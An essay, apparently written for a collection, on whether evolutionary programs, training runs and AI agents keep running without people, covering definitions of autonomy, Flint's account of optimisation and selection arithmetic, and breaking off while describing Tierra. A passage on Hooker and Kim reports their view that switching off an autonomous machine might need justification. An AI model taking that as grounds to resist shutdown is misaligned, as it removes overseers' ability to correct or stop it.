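# Whether artificial optimisation processes keep running without human oversight, and what "autonomy" means for them

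## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Artificial optimisation processes are programs and machines that improve something in many small steps, such as a guess at a number, a factory's timetable or the inner settings of a language model. An evolutionary program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one with a rule called a fitness function, and makes more copies of those that score higher. It alters the copies at random, scores them and repeats the process. A training run adjusts the numbers inside an AI model until the model makes fewer mistakes. An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that calls it repeatedly and lets it use tools to pursue a task. All of these can run overnight with nobody present. Biological evolution, on which evolutionary programs are modelled, ran for more than three billion years before anyone existed to observe it.

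The claim examined here is that AI systems and evolutionary processes are mechanisms that work without continuing human intelligence, though people may have to start them. The claim has some practical importance. Companies fail, projects lose their funding and programmers die, and it would be useful to know which of their machines would keep running.

The claim is also disputed, and much of the dispute comes from confusing three questions: whether a process needed a designer to begin, whether it needs people to continue, and whether people can still stop it. The answers can differ for the same machine.

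### The programmer behind the program

The usual objection, which comes from the debate over biological evolution, is that a programmer wrote every evolutionary program. These programs seem to produce designs that nobody drew, so people who doubt that unguided evolution could produce living things have had to explain why this doesn't count against them. *Claim CI113* (2003), an entry in the Talk.Origins Archive's catalogue of creationist arguments and replies, records their answer that "those programs must be designed themselves" and that a designer must specify the outcome. William Dembski and Robert Marks put this argument in mathematical form in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than blind guessing without repeats. A method that does well on a hard problem must therefore carry information about that problem,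 which they trace to "the action of the programmer". Dembski has since proposed the argument as a law of nature in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*.

The objection is correct as a claim about history. Pruss (2004), in *Programs, Bugs, DNA and a Design Argument*, considers the reply that some programs are produced by other programs, and the rejoinder that somebody wrote the first ones. The rejoinder holds however long the chain gets, but it doesn't help predict whether a program will still be running next year. A program that had rewritten itself for a thousand years, with nobody alive to see it, would still have had a programmer, and so would one that crashed on its first night.

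The first reply is that needing a designer to begin is not the same as needing one to continue. The archive instead replies that a painter designing a seascape doesn't show that anybody designed the sea. That is a fair answer about biology, but it doesn't settle the question about machines, because they correspond to the painting, not the sea. Writers on the other side can also miss the distinction between starting and continuing. Ye's *Rethinking AI* attacks what it calls the "Made-by-Human Hypothesis", the idea that people alone create AI, and cites evolutionary algorithms as one of the other influences. That too is a claim about where AI comes from, and it could be true of a system that stops as soon as its engineers stop supervising it.

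The reply removes an objection but does not establish the claim, because a process may depend on people for something other than its authorship. Jeavons argues from computer science that evolutionary mechanisms generally need considerable fine-tuning. Tuning done once, before the run, is part of the process's origin, but a process that someone must keep tuning as it runs still needs people. There is a separate, longer dispute about how much of the answer the programmer supplies along with the fitness function.

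### What counts as an optimisation process

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) offers a workable definition. Under this definition, a system optimises if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a wider set (the "basin of attraction"), and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of the system's parts at one moment.

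A ball in a bowl is about the simplest case. The target is the bottom, and the basin is the inside of the bowl. If you flick the ball when it is halfway down, it rolls about for longer, then settles in the same place. Other disturbances can keep it from reaching the bottom. The ball ends up on the floor if you knock it over the rim, and a cube put in its place may not slide down at all.

Flint compares this with a program of a few lines that searches for the square root of two. The program adjusts a guess, x, to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. The slope of that quantity at x is 4x(x² − 2). On each pass, the program subtracts one thousandth of the slope from the guess, a method called gradient descent. The first guess is 1, where the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. After roughly 1,300 passes, the slope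 is so close to zero that the program stops, at 1.41421356.

While the program runs, somebody can use a debugging tool to overwrite the guess with, say, 3. The next pass computes the slope at 3 and starts working back down, and the final answer comes out the same. Most programs would crash or print nonsense if an important variable were overwritten partway through. But this program recovers only from changes to the guess. If somebody changes the minus sign in the updating step to a plus, the guesses move away from the answer. If somebody cuts the power, the process ends and cannot recover, whereas the ball doesn't need a power supply.

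Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but his program does not reach the positive square root of two from every starting point. From 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns 0. From −1 it converges to the negative root. From 20 the first step overshoots to about −11.8, and the program again ends at the negative root. From 30 each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers are too big for the computer to hold. Starting points from just above 0 to about 15.8 work. These failures don't undermine the definition, since Flint insists elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a boundary. They do suggest some caution about processes that look self-sufficient, because those processes may only have been started well inside their basins.

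The definition doesn't specify where a system ends, which matters a good deal in deciding whether it runs without people. One of Flint's examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and a power source. If someone removes a wall at night, the crew puts it back the next day. This counts as an optimisation process under the definition, although humans do the repairs. Similarly, a training run together with its engineers can recover from many faults, while the computers alone can recover from fewer. Anyone who calls such a process independent should say whether they are counting the people as part of it.

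The definition also has to account for energy. A sealed system eventually runs out of it, so strictly speaking no optimisation process lasts forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system over a fixed period. Both are sensible repairs to the definition, but they set aside whether the power supply will continue, which is the question when the operator (the person or group that runs a process and pays for it) might stop paying.

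Some readers find the account too broad. *Defining optimization*, another attempt at the problem, classes simple cases like the ball as "boring optimization", on the ground that people care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. A review published alongside Flint's essay objects that the account leaves out learning, and so groups bacteria and runaway global warming with AI. That seems a serious objection if the aim is to work out which AI systems are dangerous. The breadth is more helpful for the present question, because the claim covers evolution, which has no mind, as well as machines about whose minds people disagree. However, showing that something is an optimisation process does not show that it has intelligence or goals of its own.

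### Five things a process may draw on

Flint draws the line between origin and continuation himself, in discussing a tree. Natural selection may be how the tree came to exist, but it does not drive this particular tree from seed to full height. The tree's own machinery does that, with water, nutrients and sunlight. The same essay describes what designers do as finding a way to "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". How far they can let go depends on what the process goes on drawing from outside. There are five things to check:

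- a starting design, which a person or some earlier process had to supply once;
- a standard of success, by which the process, or the people around it, tell better from worse;
- energy and hardware;
- repair, when parts wear out or the surroundings change;
- someone able to stop it.

The Beverly Clock, a mechanical clock in the physics department of the University of Otago in New Zealand, shows that these can occur separately. The watchmaker Arthur Beverly built it in 1864, and the University of Otago (2019) reports that nobody has ever wound it by hand. Air in a sealed box expands and contracts with the weather, which lifts a small weight that drives the mechanism. A temperature change of about 4°C is enough, according to the physicist Craig Rodger in 1News' *The unusual 160 year old clock which could run forever* (2023).

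Beverly died in October 1907, according to OUR Heritage's *Arthur Beverly*, and his clock has outlasted him by more than a century. But an ordinary household clock stops within days or weeks if nobody winds it, even if its designer is still alive.

The Beverly Clock does have a caretaker. Myles Thayer had been doing the job for 15 years when 1News interviewed him. The clock has stopped several times because the mechanism needed cleaning, a part failed, or the department moved. It also stops when the temperature stays too steady, but then it starts again when the weather changes. The clock "runs by itself" in the sense that nobody has to supply its energy, but it still needs people to clean and repair it.

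The Royal Gazette reports that the clock in the tower of St Peter's Church in Bermuda stopped after storms blew sand into it. "No one was maintaining it," one of the restorers explained. A clock can keep running after its last caretaker leaves, until the first fault it cannot withstand, so it is easy to assume in the meantime that it needs no repair.

The standard of success can lie outside a process that runs by itself. If someone moves the hands of a mechanical clock forward an hour, the clock stays an hour fast until a person compares it with the official time and resets it. By Flint's test, then, a clock is not an optimisation process with respect to telling the time, however long it runs. The square-root program is an optimisation process, because it contains its standard, the expression (x² − 2)², and applies it without anyone watching. Even then, part of the standard can lie outside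 the program. Pruss observes that two programs can match byte for byte and yet the same behaviour can be a bug in one and a feature in the other, because their programmers intended different things.

Needing nobody and being unstoppable are different conditions. The Beverly Clock needs hardly anybody, but anyone who can reach its works can stop it with a finger. If the room were locked and the key lost, the clock would keep running exactly as before. Losing the person who could stop a process doesn't change how the process runs, but it removes human oversight, which means having someone watching who can correct the process or stop it.

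### Training runs, models and agents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make the AI systems at issue. A model is a neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This process broadly resembles the square-root program, but it adjusts billions of numbers instead of one, and many different settings of the weights can achieve the low error it aims for. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer and partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics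 or code.

Human work is spread unevenly across these stages. People collect, clean and label the data, and the report calls post-training "highly labour-intensive", though artificially generated data is reducing the labour. The inner loop of pre-training needs no human judgement from one step to the next, but it needs an enormous supply of chips and electricity throughout. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run has a built-in standard of success, as the square-root program does, but the weather alone could not keep it running.

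The finished model is a set of stored numbers, not a running process. It produces output only when a computer feeds it an input and calculates the result, a step engineers call inference. A stored model that nothing calls does not improve or pursue anything. Whether it "runs without people" therefore depends on what is calling it.

In an agent, another program (the scaffolding) calls the model. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has, but "autonomously" could mean several things here. The scaffolding sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a next step, such as opening a web page or running a command. The scaffolding carries out the step, adds the result to the record and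 calls the model again. If somebody breaks a file while an agent is trying to make software pass its tests, the next test results will show the failure, and a capable agent will usually fix the file and continue. This is recovery from disturbance in Flint's sense.

An agent can depend on several different parties. One company trained the model, another may have written the scaffolding, and a third may own the computers. A user often sets the standard of success in just a sentence or two. Even if that user forgets the task, the loop will keep calling the model until it finishes, reaches a limit that somebody set, or uses up the money in the account that pays for the calls.

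## What "autonomy" means when said of a machine

Engineers and lawyers mostly use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, which is carrying out a task without step-by-step human direction. An agent that keeps working after its user has forgotten the task is autonomous in this sense. Some theoretical biologists mean self-maintenance, which is producing or obtaining what a process itself needs in order to continue. A biologist might therefore say the agent is not autonomous, because it does nothing to keep its own computer in repair. In the philosophy of AI, the word often means goal autonomy, which is setting and revising one's own final goals. A moral philosopher might also deny that the agent is autonomous, because it never chose the task. Followers of Immanuel Kant use a stricter definition, which is acting on a law that one gives oneself as a rational being.

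### Working without step-by-step direction

*Autonomy*, a University of Queensland guide to the legal debate, explains the engineering sense of the word. A system is autonomous in a task if it can perform that task without real-time interaction with a human operator, though designers and operators still set its goals and rules. Autonomy in this sense is always independence from somebody, and it varies from task to task. An aircraft that plots its own course and lands itself still needs people to refuel and service it. People call it an "autonomous aircraft" because it performs the functions they have decided are critical without a pilot. The term is unhelpful for judging whether the aircraft would keep flying after the airline went bankrupt, because refuelling would then be as critical as any other function.

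The guide describes two measures of autonomy: how often a person has to step in, and how general that person's instructions can be. An aircraft is more autonomous if its pilot can order a flight from Melbourne to Brisbane than if the pilot must enter coordinates, altitudes and speeds. The two measures can give different results. A dishwasher runs for an hour without attention, but the instructions a person gives it can be no more general than its buttons allow.

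Some writers use "autonomous" more strictly. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, separate automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine follows a fixed program, learns nothing, cannot choose new goals and is highly predictable. Their example is a driverless subway, whereas the Queensland guide lists driverless trains among the things that people call autonomous. The distinction helps in guessing how a machine will cope with surroundings its designers didn't foresee. It matters less for deciding whether anyone has to be at the controls, because the subway runs without a driver whether it is called automatic or autonomous. Operational autonomy covers both kinds of machine.

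Legal definitions of autonomy are easy for a machine to meet. *What is AI?*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, explains the definition of an AI system that its member countries agreed on. It describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated the work to it. When the countries revised the definition in 2023, they deleted the words "human-defined" before "objectives", but the OECD's explanatory memorandum still holds that a system's objectives always trace back to a human who started its development. Like pointing to the programmer behind a program, this is a claim about where the objectives came from.

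Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a system must have some autonomy to count as an AI system. Article 3(1) refers to systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and one of the Act's introductory recitals explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "some degree" very broadly. A system meets the condition even if a person has to supply every input manually, provided that it generates the output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it. Only systems designed to work solely under full manual operation fail to meet it. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

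A chatbot that does nothing until someone types a question passes this test easily. A thermostat probably passes it too, but it falls outside the Act because it follows rules that people wrote and does not infer how to produce its outputs. Being an AI system under European law is therefore no evidence that something could run unattended for a weekend. The degree of autonomy matters more later, when a provider has to plan human oversight.

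The U.S. military classifies a weapon as autonomous according to whether it can choose its own targets. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The 2012 version had "a human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion of "human". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. How well a weapon flies or navigates by itself does not affect its classification.

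The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive does not require a human "in the loop" to approve each attack, though Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that officials and experts often cite such a requirement. It does require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or get further instructions.

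The directive doesn't apply to mines, although a buried mine is arguably the weapon that best fits the ordinary idea of a machine running without people, since it can explode decades after the army that laid it has left. The Pentagon is regulating decisions about force, not how long a device can last unattended.

These classifications depend as much on what a machine is permitted to do as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the owners changed that procedure, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. Drones had this capacity by the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy radar emitters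 by itself. The directive's 2023 wording may not last, because a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

Researchers have begun to grade AI agents in much the same way. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs consent or gets stuck, and an observer can watch the work and use an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a very capable model can have the lowest level of autonomy if its developer makes it wait for orders.

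At the highest level of the scale, the user is an observer. There is no level for an agent whose user has died, and perhaps none is needed, since an agent that requires nothing from its observer will work the same way when no one is there. But the scale measures only what the user does during a task. It leaves out the people who pay for the computing and repair the machines, and an agent at the top level may depend on them as heavily as one at the bottom.

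### Keeping oneself going

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-production, for what they thought distinguished living things. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, summarises the test that grew out of their work. An autonomous system is a network of interdependent processes whose activity produces and maintains the boundary that makes it a single thing. That activity also determines which disturbances the system can survive. A living cell is the standard example, because its chemistry builds the membrane that keeps the chemistry from leaking away. A car factory fails the test because it produces cars and has to be built by someone else.

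Montévil and Mossio's *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015) offers a more exact version. A constraint, in their sense, channels a process without changing over the time the process takes, as blood vessels do when they direct oxygen to the tissues. Over longer periods the vessels wear out, and the body rebuilds them through processes that need other constraints, some of which depend on the oxygen the vessels deliver. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another in a loop like this. One can test for closure by finding what replaces a part that the process relies on, then what replaces whatever does the replacing, and so on, and checking whether they are all inside the system.

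A training run fails the test because it does not maintain the hardware it depends on. The chips channel current through the calculation and are not used up by it, but they eventually fail, and their replacements come from a factory that the training run does nothing to maintain. The Beverly Clock also fails, because it depends on a caretaker for repairs.

Closure concerns the parts that organise a process. An organism may take in any amount of energy and raw material as long as it builds those parts itself. A bacterium can therefore meet this standard even though it needs sugar that it didn't make. Self-maintenance needn't be so strict, because obtaining a part can serve as well as producing it, as when a hermit crab finds its shell. By this looser standard, an agent whose earnings covered its running costs would go some way towards self-maintenance, though people would still make and repair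 the computers it rented.

Almost anything would count as autonomous if the system's boundary were drawn widely enough. A data centre would, for instance, if its technicians and suppliers were counted as part of it, but people would still be doing the repairs, as with Flint's sealed building crew.

Roboticists tend to use "autonomy" for performing tasks independently, and philosophers for choosing goals. One line of thought in the philosophy of robotics gives upkeep a larger role by using it to connect the two meanings. On this view, a system's goals are genuinely its own because it has a body and must keep working to hold that body stable. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C but isn't harmed if the room gets cold, whereas a bacterium dies if it keeps failing to find food.

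That difference is real, and it explains why it sounds natural to say that a bacterium needs sugar but forced to say that a thermostat needs warmth. The proposal is less convincing as a complete account of what makes a goal a system's own. A hunger striker acts against the upkeep of her body, yet her goal is fully her own. The bacterium maintains its body but cannot decide to live for something other than sugar. Having a body to maintain may therefore give a system something to lose without letting it choose what it pursues.

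### Choosing one's own goals

Almost any useful agent sets some goals for itself. An agent told to make a piece of software pass its tests may decide to rewrite a particular file without anyone suggesting it. Rewriting the file is an intermediate goal, which the agent adopts because it serves the final one. Some definitions of autonomy in the AI literature require more than this. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) cites one that requires goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents".

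Pianca and Santucci describe three kinds of robot that fall between the two. Some learn how to do an assigned task, some choose which of several tasks to practise, and some discover possible tasks for themselves. The last kind may start with an instruction as general as "be curious", but a programmer still chose that instruction. Pianca and Santucci reserve "full autonomy" for an agent that decides its own ultimate ends, a usage they take from the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020). In 2022 they considered full autonomy entirely hypothetical.

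Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would ever change its final goals. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that an intelligent agent would normally have reason to keep them. Suppose an agent's one final goal is to catalogue the world's beetles, and it considers switching to stamps. It can judge the switch only by its current goal, and it would catalogue fewer beetles if it switched, so it declines.

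Pianca and Santucci report that Totschnig rejects this. He argues that people do change their ultimate ends and reorganise their lives around new ones, so a rational machine might too. He regards the ability to review one's ends as a sign of intelligence. He also argues that an agent understands its goals through its picture of the world, so its goals may have to change when that picture improves.

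The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. A banker who enters a monastery may never have had a single, definite final goal to abandon, and may have found a better way to get something he had always vaguely wanted. Bostrom's argument is about agents with definite goals. The point about understanding is harder to answer. Suppose an agent's final goal is to protect a village's cattle from witches. Once it learns that there are no witches, it can't decide what to do next by estimating how many cows each option would save from witchcraft. It has to reinterpret the goal or drop it. But the agent revises its goal because the original contained a mistake, so the example doesn't show that a rational agent would exchange a workable goal for another.

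A system has goal autonomy only if it sets or revises its own goals. Its goals can also change without its choosing, as when engineers retrain it or a fault corrupts it. Some objectives were never anyone's choice. The OECD points out that when a system learns from data, its engineer may not know what objectives are implicit in the data. Having objectives that no human picked doesn't give a system goal autonomy. If it did, a bacterium would have goal autonomy too, since nobody picked its objectives either.

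Wheeler takes a graded account of autonomy from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. A system has more autonomy the more its experience has shaped its behaviour, the more that behaviour arises from its internal organisation instead of an outside design, and the better it can reflect on and alter its own mechanisms. A system can do well on one of these criteria and poorly on the others, as Craig Reynolds's simulated birds do. Each bird follows three simple rules, which are roughly to avoid crowding its neighbours, to stay near them and to match their speed. Together the birds form a flock that flows round obstacles, although none of the rules describes a flock. The birds do well on self-organisation, but with such simple rules they have nothing that experience could alter and no means of reflecting on their own mechanisms.

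Wheeler thinks that even a high score on all of Boden's measures is not enough for full autonomy. A fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at a life-plan of its own and revise it in light of experience and evidence, though it is hard to say what makes a plan the agent's own. A rough test of autonomy, then, is whether a system gives up a final goal because of something it has learned. Surprising its makers, as Reynolds's flock might have done, is not enough.

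A system with goal autonomy might still be very fragile. A patient on a ventilator has goal autonomy because she can decide what matters to her and refuse a treatment, but she would die within minutes if the power and the staff failed. A bacterium can maintain itself but has no goal autonomy.

### Giving oneself a law

Hooker and Kim think that much of the worry about autonomous machines comes from treating autonomy as freedom from constraint. Drawing on Kant, they argue that behaviour counts as autonomous action only if it has two explanations: a physical cause, such as nerves or circuits, and a set of reasons that one can sensibly attribute to the agent. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only a physical cause, while holding your breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason.

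Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for any agent to whom they apply, so an agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Lying because it is convenient fails this test. If everybody did so, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being convenient. Hooker and Kim hold that ethical principles are simply conditions of this kind. An unethical act therefore has no coherent reasons behind it, which makes it mere behaviour and not autonomous action. A truly autonomous machine would therefore be ethical, and the dangerous machine is one that is only independent of human control.

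They consider what building a truly autonomous machine would involve, without claiming that anyone can or should build one. The machine would need if-then rules whose "if" part states the real reason for acting, in full generality. They imagine an ambulance whose designer has written separate rules for using the siren on non-emergency trips, one for each route and hour. Each rule is so narrow that traffic would hardly change even if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all of them is to arrive sooner, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, other drivers would stop giving way.

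The conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is partly true by definition. If a machine lied to its users for convenience, Hooker and Kim could reclassify the lie as mere behaviour, which would not help the users. The argument gives builders a standard to aim at, but no grounds for trusting the machines that companies now sell as autonomous. A familiar objection to Kant also applies to its central premise. A ruthless man might accept that everyone in his position should be ruthless too, and expect to win. Hooker and Kim would answer that he is then endorsing interference with his own plans, which is a contradiction, but he might reply that he is only accepting a risk.

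The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) argues against calling machines autonomous. It says autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, which robots and AI lack because programming and outside inputs determine what they do. It describes them as independent instead. A care robot, for example, can remind a patient to take a pill but cannot consider whether reminding her is right. The article warns that people who call such a machine autonomous may give up their own responsibility for what it does.

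The appeal to programming is weak, because if being determined ruled out autonomy, it would rule out ours too. Hooker and Kim accept that physical causes determine human decisions, which is why they base autonomy on a second explanation, in terms of reasons. The part of the Cape Town argument about understanding and answerability is stronger. A language model can write several sensible paragraphs on whether to remind the patient, so "pre-programmed instructions" no longer describes every machine well. But someone would have to show that those paragraphs are the model's reasons for what it does, and not just the kind of text people write when they give reasons.

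The two positions are closer about existing machines than their titles suggest, since both describe independence from human control as something less than autonomy. They would disagree about a future machine that acted on coherent reasons. Hooker and Kim's principles protect any autonomous agent, human or not, so people would need a justification for interfering with such a machine's plans, and possibly for switching it off.

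### Six cases

The table below applies the four tests to six cases. A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines over a network. The scheduled agent is one that another program starts at a set time each day.

| Case | Operational autonomy | Self-maintenance | Goal autonomy | Kantian self-legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-up toy | Yes, until the spring runs down | No | No | No |
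| Thermostat | Yes, in controlling temperature | No; it needs outside power and repair | No; a person sets the dial | No |
| Bacterial culture | Yes, for a task such as souring milk | Yes, while food lasts | No; the cells cannot revise what they seek | No |
| Computer worm | Yes | In part; it replaces lost copies, but not computers | No | No |
| Trained model at rest | No; nothing happens until a program calls it | No | No | No |
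| AI agent on a schedule | Yes, within its task and budget | No, if someone else pays and makes repairs | Not shown; it chooses intermediate goals | Not shown |

If you start the toy, leave the room and come back after ten seconds, everything in the table except the stored model will still be working. This establishes operational autonomy in five cases, for ten seconds, and nothing in the other columns. It doesn't distinguish the toy, which is using up a spring it cannot rewind, from the culture, in which the bacteria are reproducing.

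A longer absence rules out the toy, but duration alone doesn't separate the other cases. A thermostat on mains power may work for twenty years without maintaining itself, because the electricity company keeps supplying power. The bacteria do maintain themselves, but a culture in a sealed flask may last only days before the food runs out, unless a technician moves some cells to a fresh flask. Duration depends on what the surroundings supply as well as on what the process can do for itself. The stored model can last longest of all, but it isn't running while it sits on a disk.

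A computer worm is harder to classify. If an administrator deletes it from one computer, a copy on another may reinstall it, which is closer to self-repair than anything a clock can do. The worm can keep running without its author, but every copy depends on computers that other people power and maintain, and usually on their failure to fix the flaw through which it spreads.

The senses of autonomy are easiest to confuse in a scheduled agent, because it uses the language of plans and reasons. Suppose one starts at six each morning, checks a shop's stock and orders whatever is low, and nobody has read its reports for a year. The year of orders shows that it can do the job without direction. It does not show that the agent wants to keep the shelves full, though that would be a natural way to describe it. Throughout the year, the computing was charged to somebody's account, and the manager's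 original instruction remained the standard of success. If the agent stopped ordering after learning that the shop had closed, that would be a better reason to look for goal autonomy than another year of deliveries, though it might only have been following a more general instruction to serve the shop's interests.

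## How selection works when nobody selects

A process can get better at something without having any goals. A population of bacteria kept in the same kind of flask for years becomes better at living there, although no bacterium is trying to improve the population and nobody picks out the good ones. Charles Darwin called this mechanism natural selection, a slightly unfortunate name because it suggests that somebody does the selecting.

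### Three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must vary. The variation must be heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. And some variants must leave more offspring than others because of their differences.

Suppose a few bacteria in a dish have a protein that pumps out an antibiotic, and someone adds the antibiotic. The bacteria with the pump keep dividing, their daughters have the pump too, and soon most of the bacteria in the dish have it. The pump wouldn't spread this way if any one of the conditions were missing. If every cell already had the pump, the proportion couldn't change. If daughters got pumps at random, regardless of whether their mothers had them, the next generation would be no more resistant than the last. And if nobody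 added the antibiotic, and making the pump didn't slow the bacteria's growth, the proportion would change only by chance.

These conditions don't require genes or even life. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that natural selection is an algorithm, a procedure whose result doesn't depend on who or what carries out the steps. Long division is also an algorithm. It works in pencil or chalk, and a pupil who follows the steps gets the right answer without understanding why. Dennett also described a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people enter and the loser of each toss drops out, after ten rounds one person has won ten tosses in a row. The organisers can promise such a winner in advance, even though nobody can influence the tosses.

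Dennett is right that no step needs understanding, but the algorithm guarantees only that variants that copy faster will tend to become more common. It doesn't guarantee an eye or a wing, just as the coin-tossing tournament doesn't guarantee a winner who is good at tossing coins. Whether selection builds anything complicated depends on which variants arise and which traits their environment favours. Several groups have used computers to test whether it does.

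### The arithmetic

Two equations describe what selection does to a population from one generation to the next. George Price published the more general one in the early 1970s, and R. A. Fisher the narrower one in 1930. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives both in steps of one generation before adapting them to AI systems that design their own successors. Price's equation is:

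Z(t + 1) − Z(t) = Cov(f, z) / F + Σ sᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

- t counts generations, and i labels a type of individual.
- fᵢ is the fitness of type i, meaning the average number of offspring each member leaves. F is the average fitness of the whole population.
- zᵢ is any measurable trait of type i, such as length. Z(t) is the population's average for that trait in generation t.
- Cov(f, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the population average of (fᵢ − F)(zᵢ − Z). It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.
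- sᵢ is the share of all offspring that have a parent of type i.
- zᵢ′ is the average trait among those offspring. It differs from zᵢ when copying is imperfect.
- Σ means adding up over all the types.

The first term on the right is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of copying errors. Fisher's theorem is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and copying is perfect. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, Var(f), so the equation shrinks to:

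F(t + 1) − F(t) = Var(f) / F

A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls, and it goes on rising as long as individuals differ in fitness.

In a population where ordinary members leave one copy each per generation, members of a variant leave 1.1 on average. The variant starts at 1% of the population, so average fitness is 1.001. If the trait is scored as 1 for the variant and 0 for everyone else, the average trait is the variant's share of the population. Price's first term is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 1.001, or about 0.001, so the share rises from 1% to about 1.1%.

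Each generation multiplies the ratio of variants to ordinary members by 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so the variant reaches half the population when 1.1 to the power t equals 99, or t = log 99 / log 1.1, which is about 48.2. The variant therefore passes half in the 49th generation. After 24 generations it makes up only 9% of the population, and it doesn't pass 99% until the 97th. By Fisher's theorem, the start and finish are slow because there is little variance in fitness when nearly all members are alike. Average fitness rises about 24 times faster at the halfway point than at the beginning.

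This calculation assumes a population large enough for luck to even out. A variant with only one copy can vanish by chance, however good it is. The calculation also assumes perfect copying. If 1% of the variant's offspring come out ordinary, the variant levels off at about 89% of the population. If more than about 9% come out ordinary, it dies out, even though it still copies faster than anything else in the population.

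The fastest copier doesn't always win. Harris illustrates this with a landscape in which height stands for fitness. On a tall, narrow peak, almost every mutant is much less fit than its parents, while on a low, broad hill most mutants are nearly as fit. With enough mutation, the population ends up on the hill. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

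### Where the fitness comes from

The equations take f as given. A dairy farmer can determine it by deciding which bulls to breed from, and so can a drought.

In a genetic algorithm, the standard kind of evolutionary program, a person writes the fitness function, which for a factory's timetable might count late orders. Nobody looks at the candidate timetables, so in one sense nobody selects. But a person decided to judge them by late orders, and the timetables do nothing themselves, since the program's main loop copies them.

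Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, contrast this centrally run loop with environmental selection, in which individuals reproduce and die through their own activity. They want to build physical systems that evolve by environmental selection, perhaps with robots, and they acknowledge the loss of control. They note that keeping a population at a fixed size is trivial in a genetic algorithm, but an evolving population of robots or bacteria may die out or grow explosively.

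Something similar can happen inside a computer. Programs share a limited memory, each has to copy itself, and none is given a score. A program that gets copied more is fitter, whatever the reason.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the best-known early system of this sort. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra, with room in its memory for 60,000 instructions. He wrote a single program of 80 instructions by hand and put it in. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory of that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.

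Ray's operating system gives each program a turn on the processor. When memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make many errors are deleted sooner. Copying introduces one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and random changes also occur throughout memory at a lower rate.

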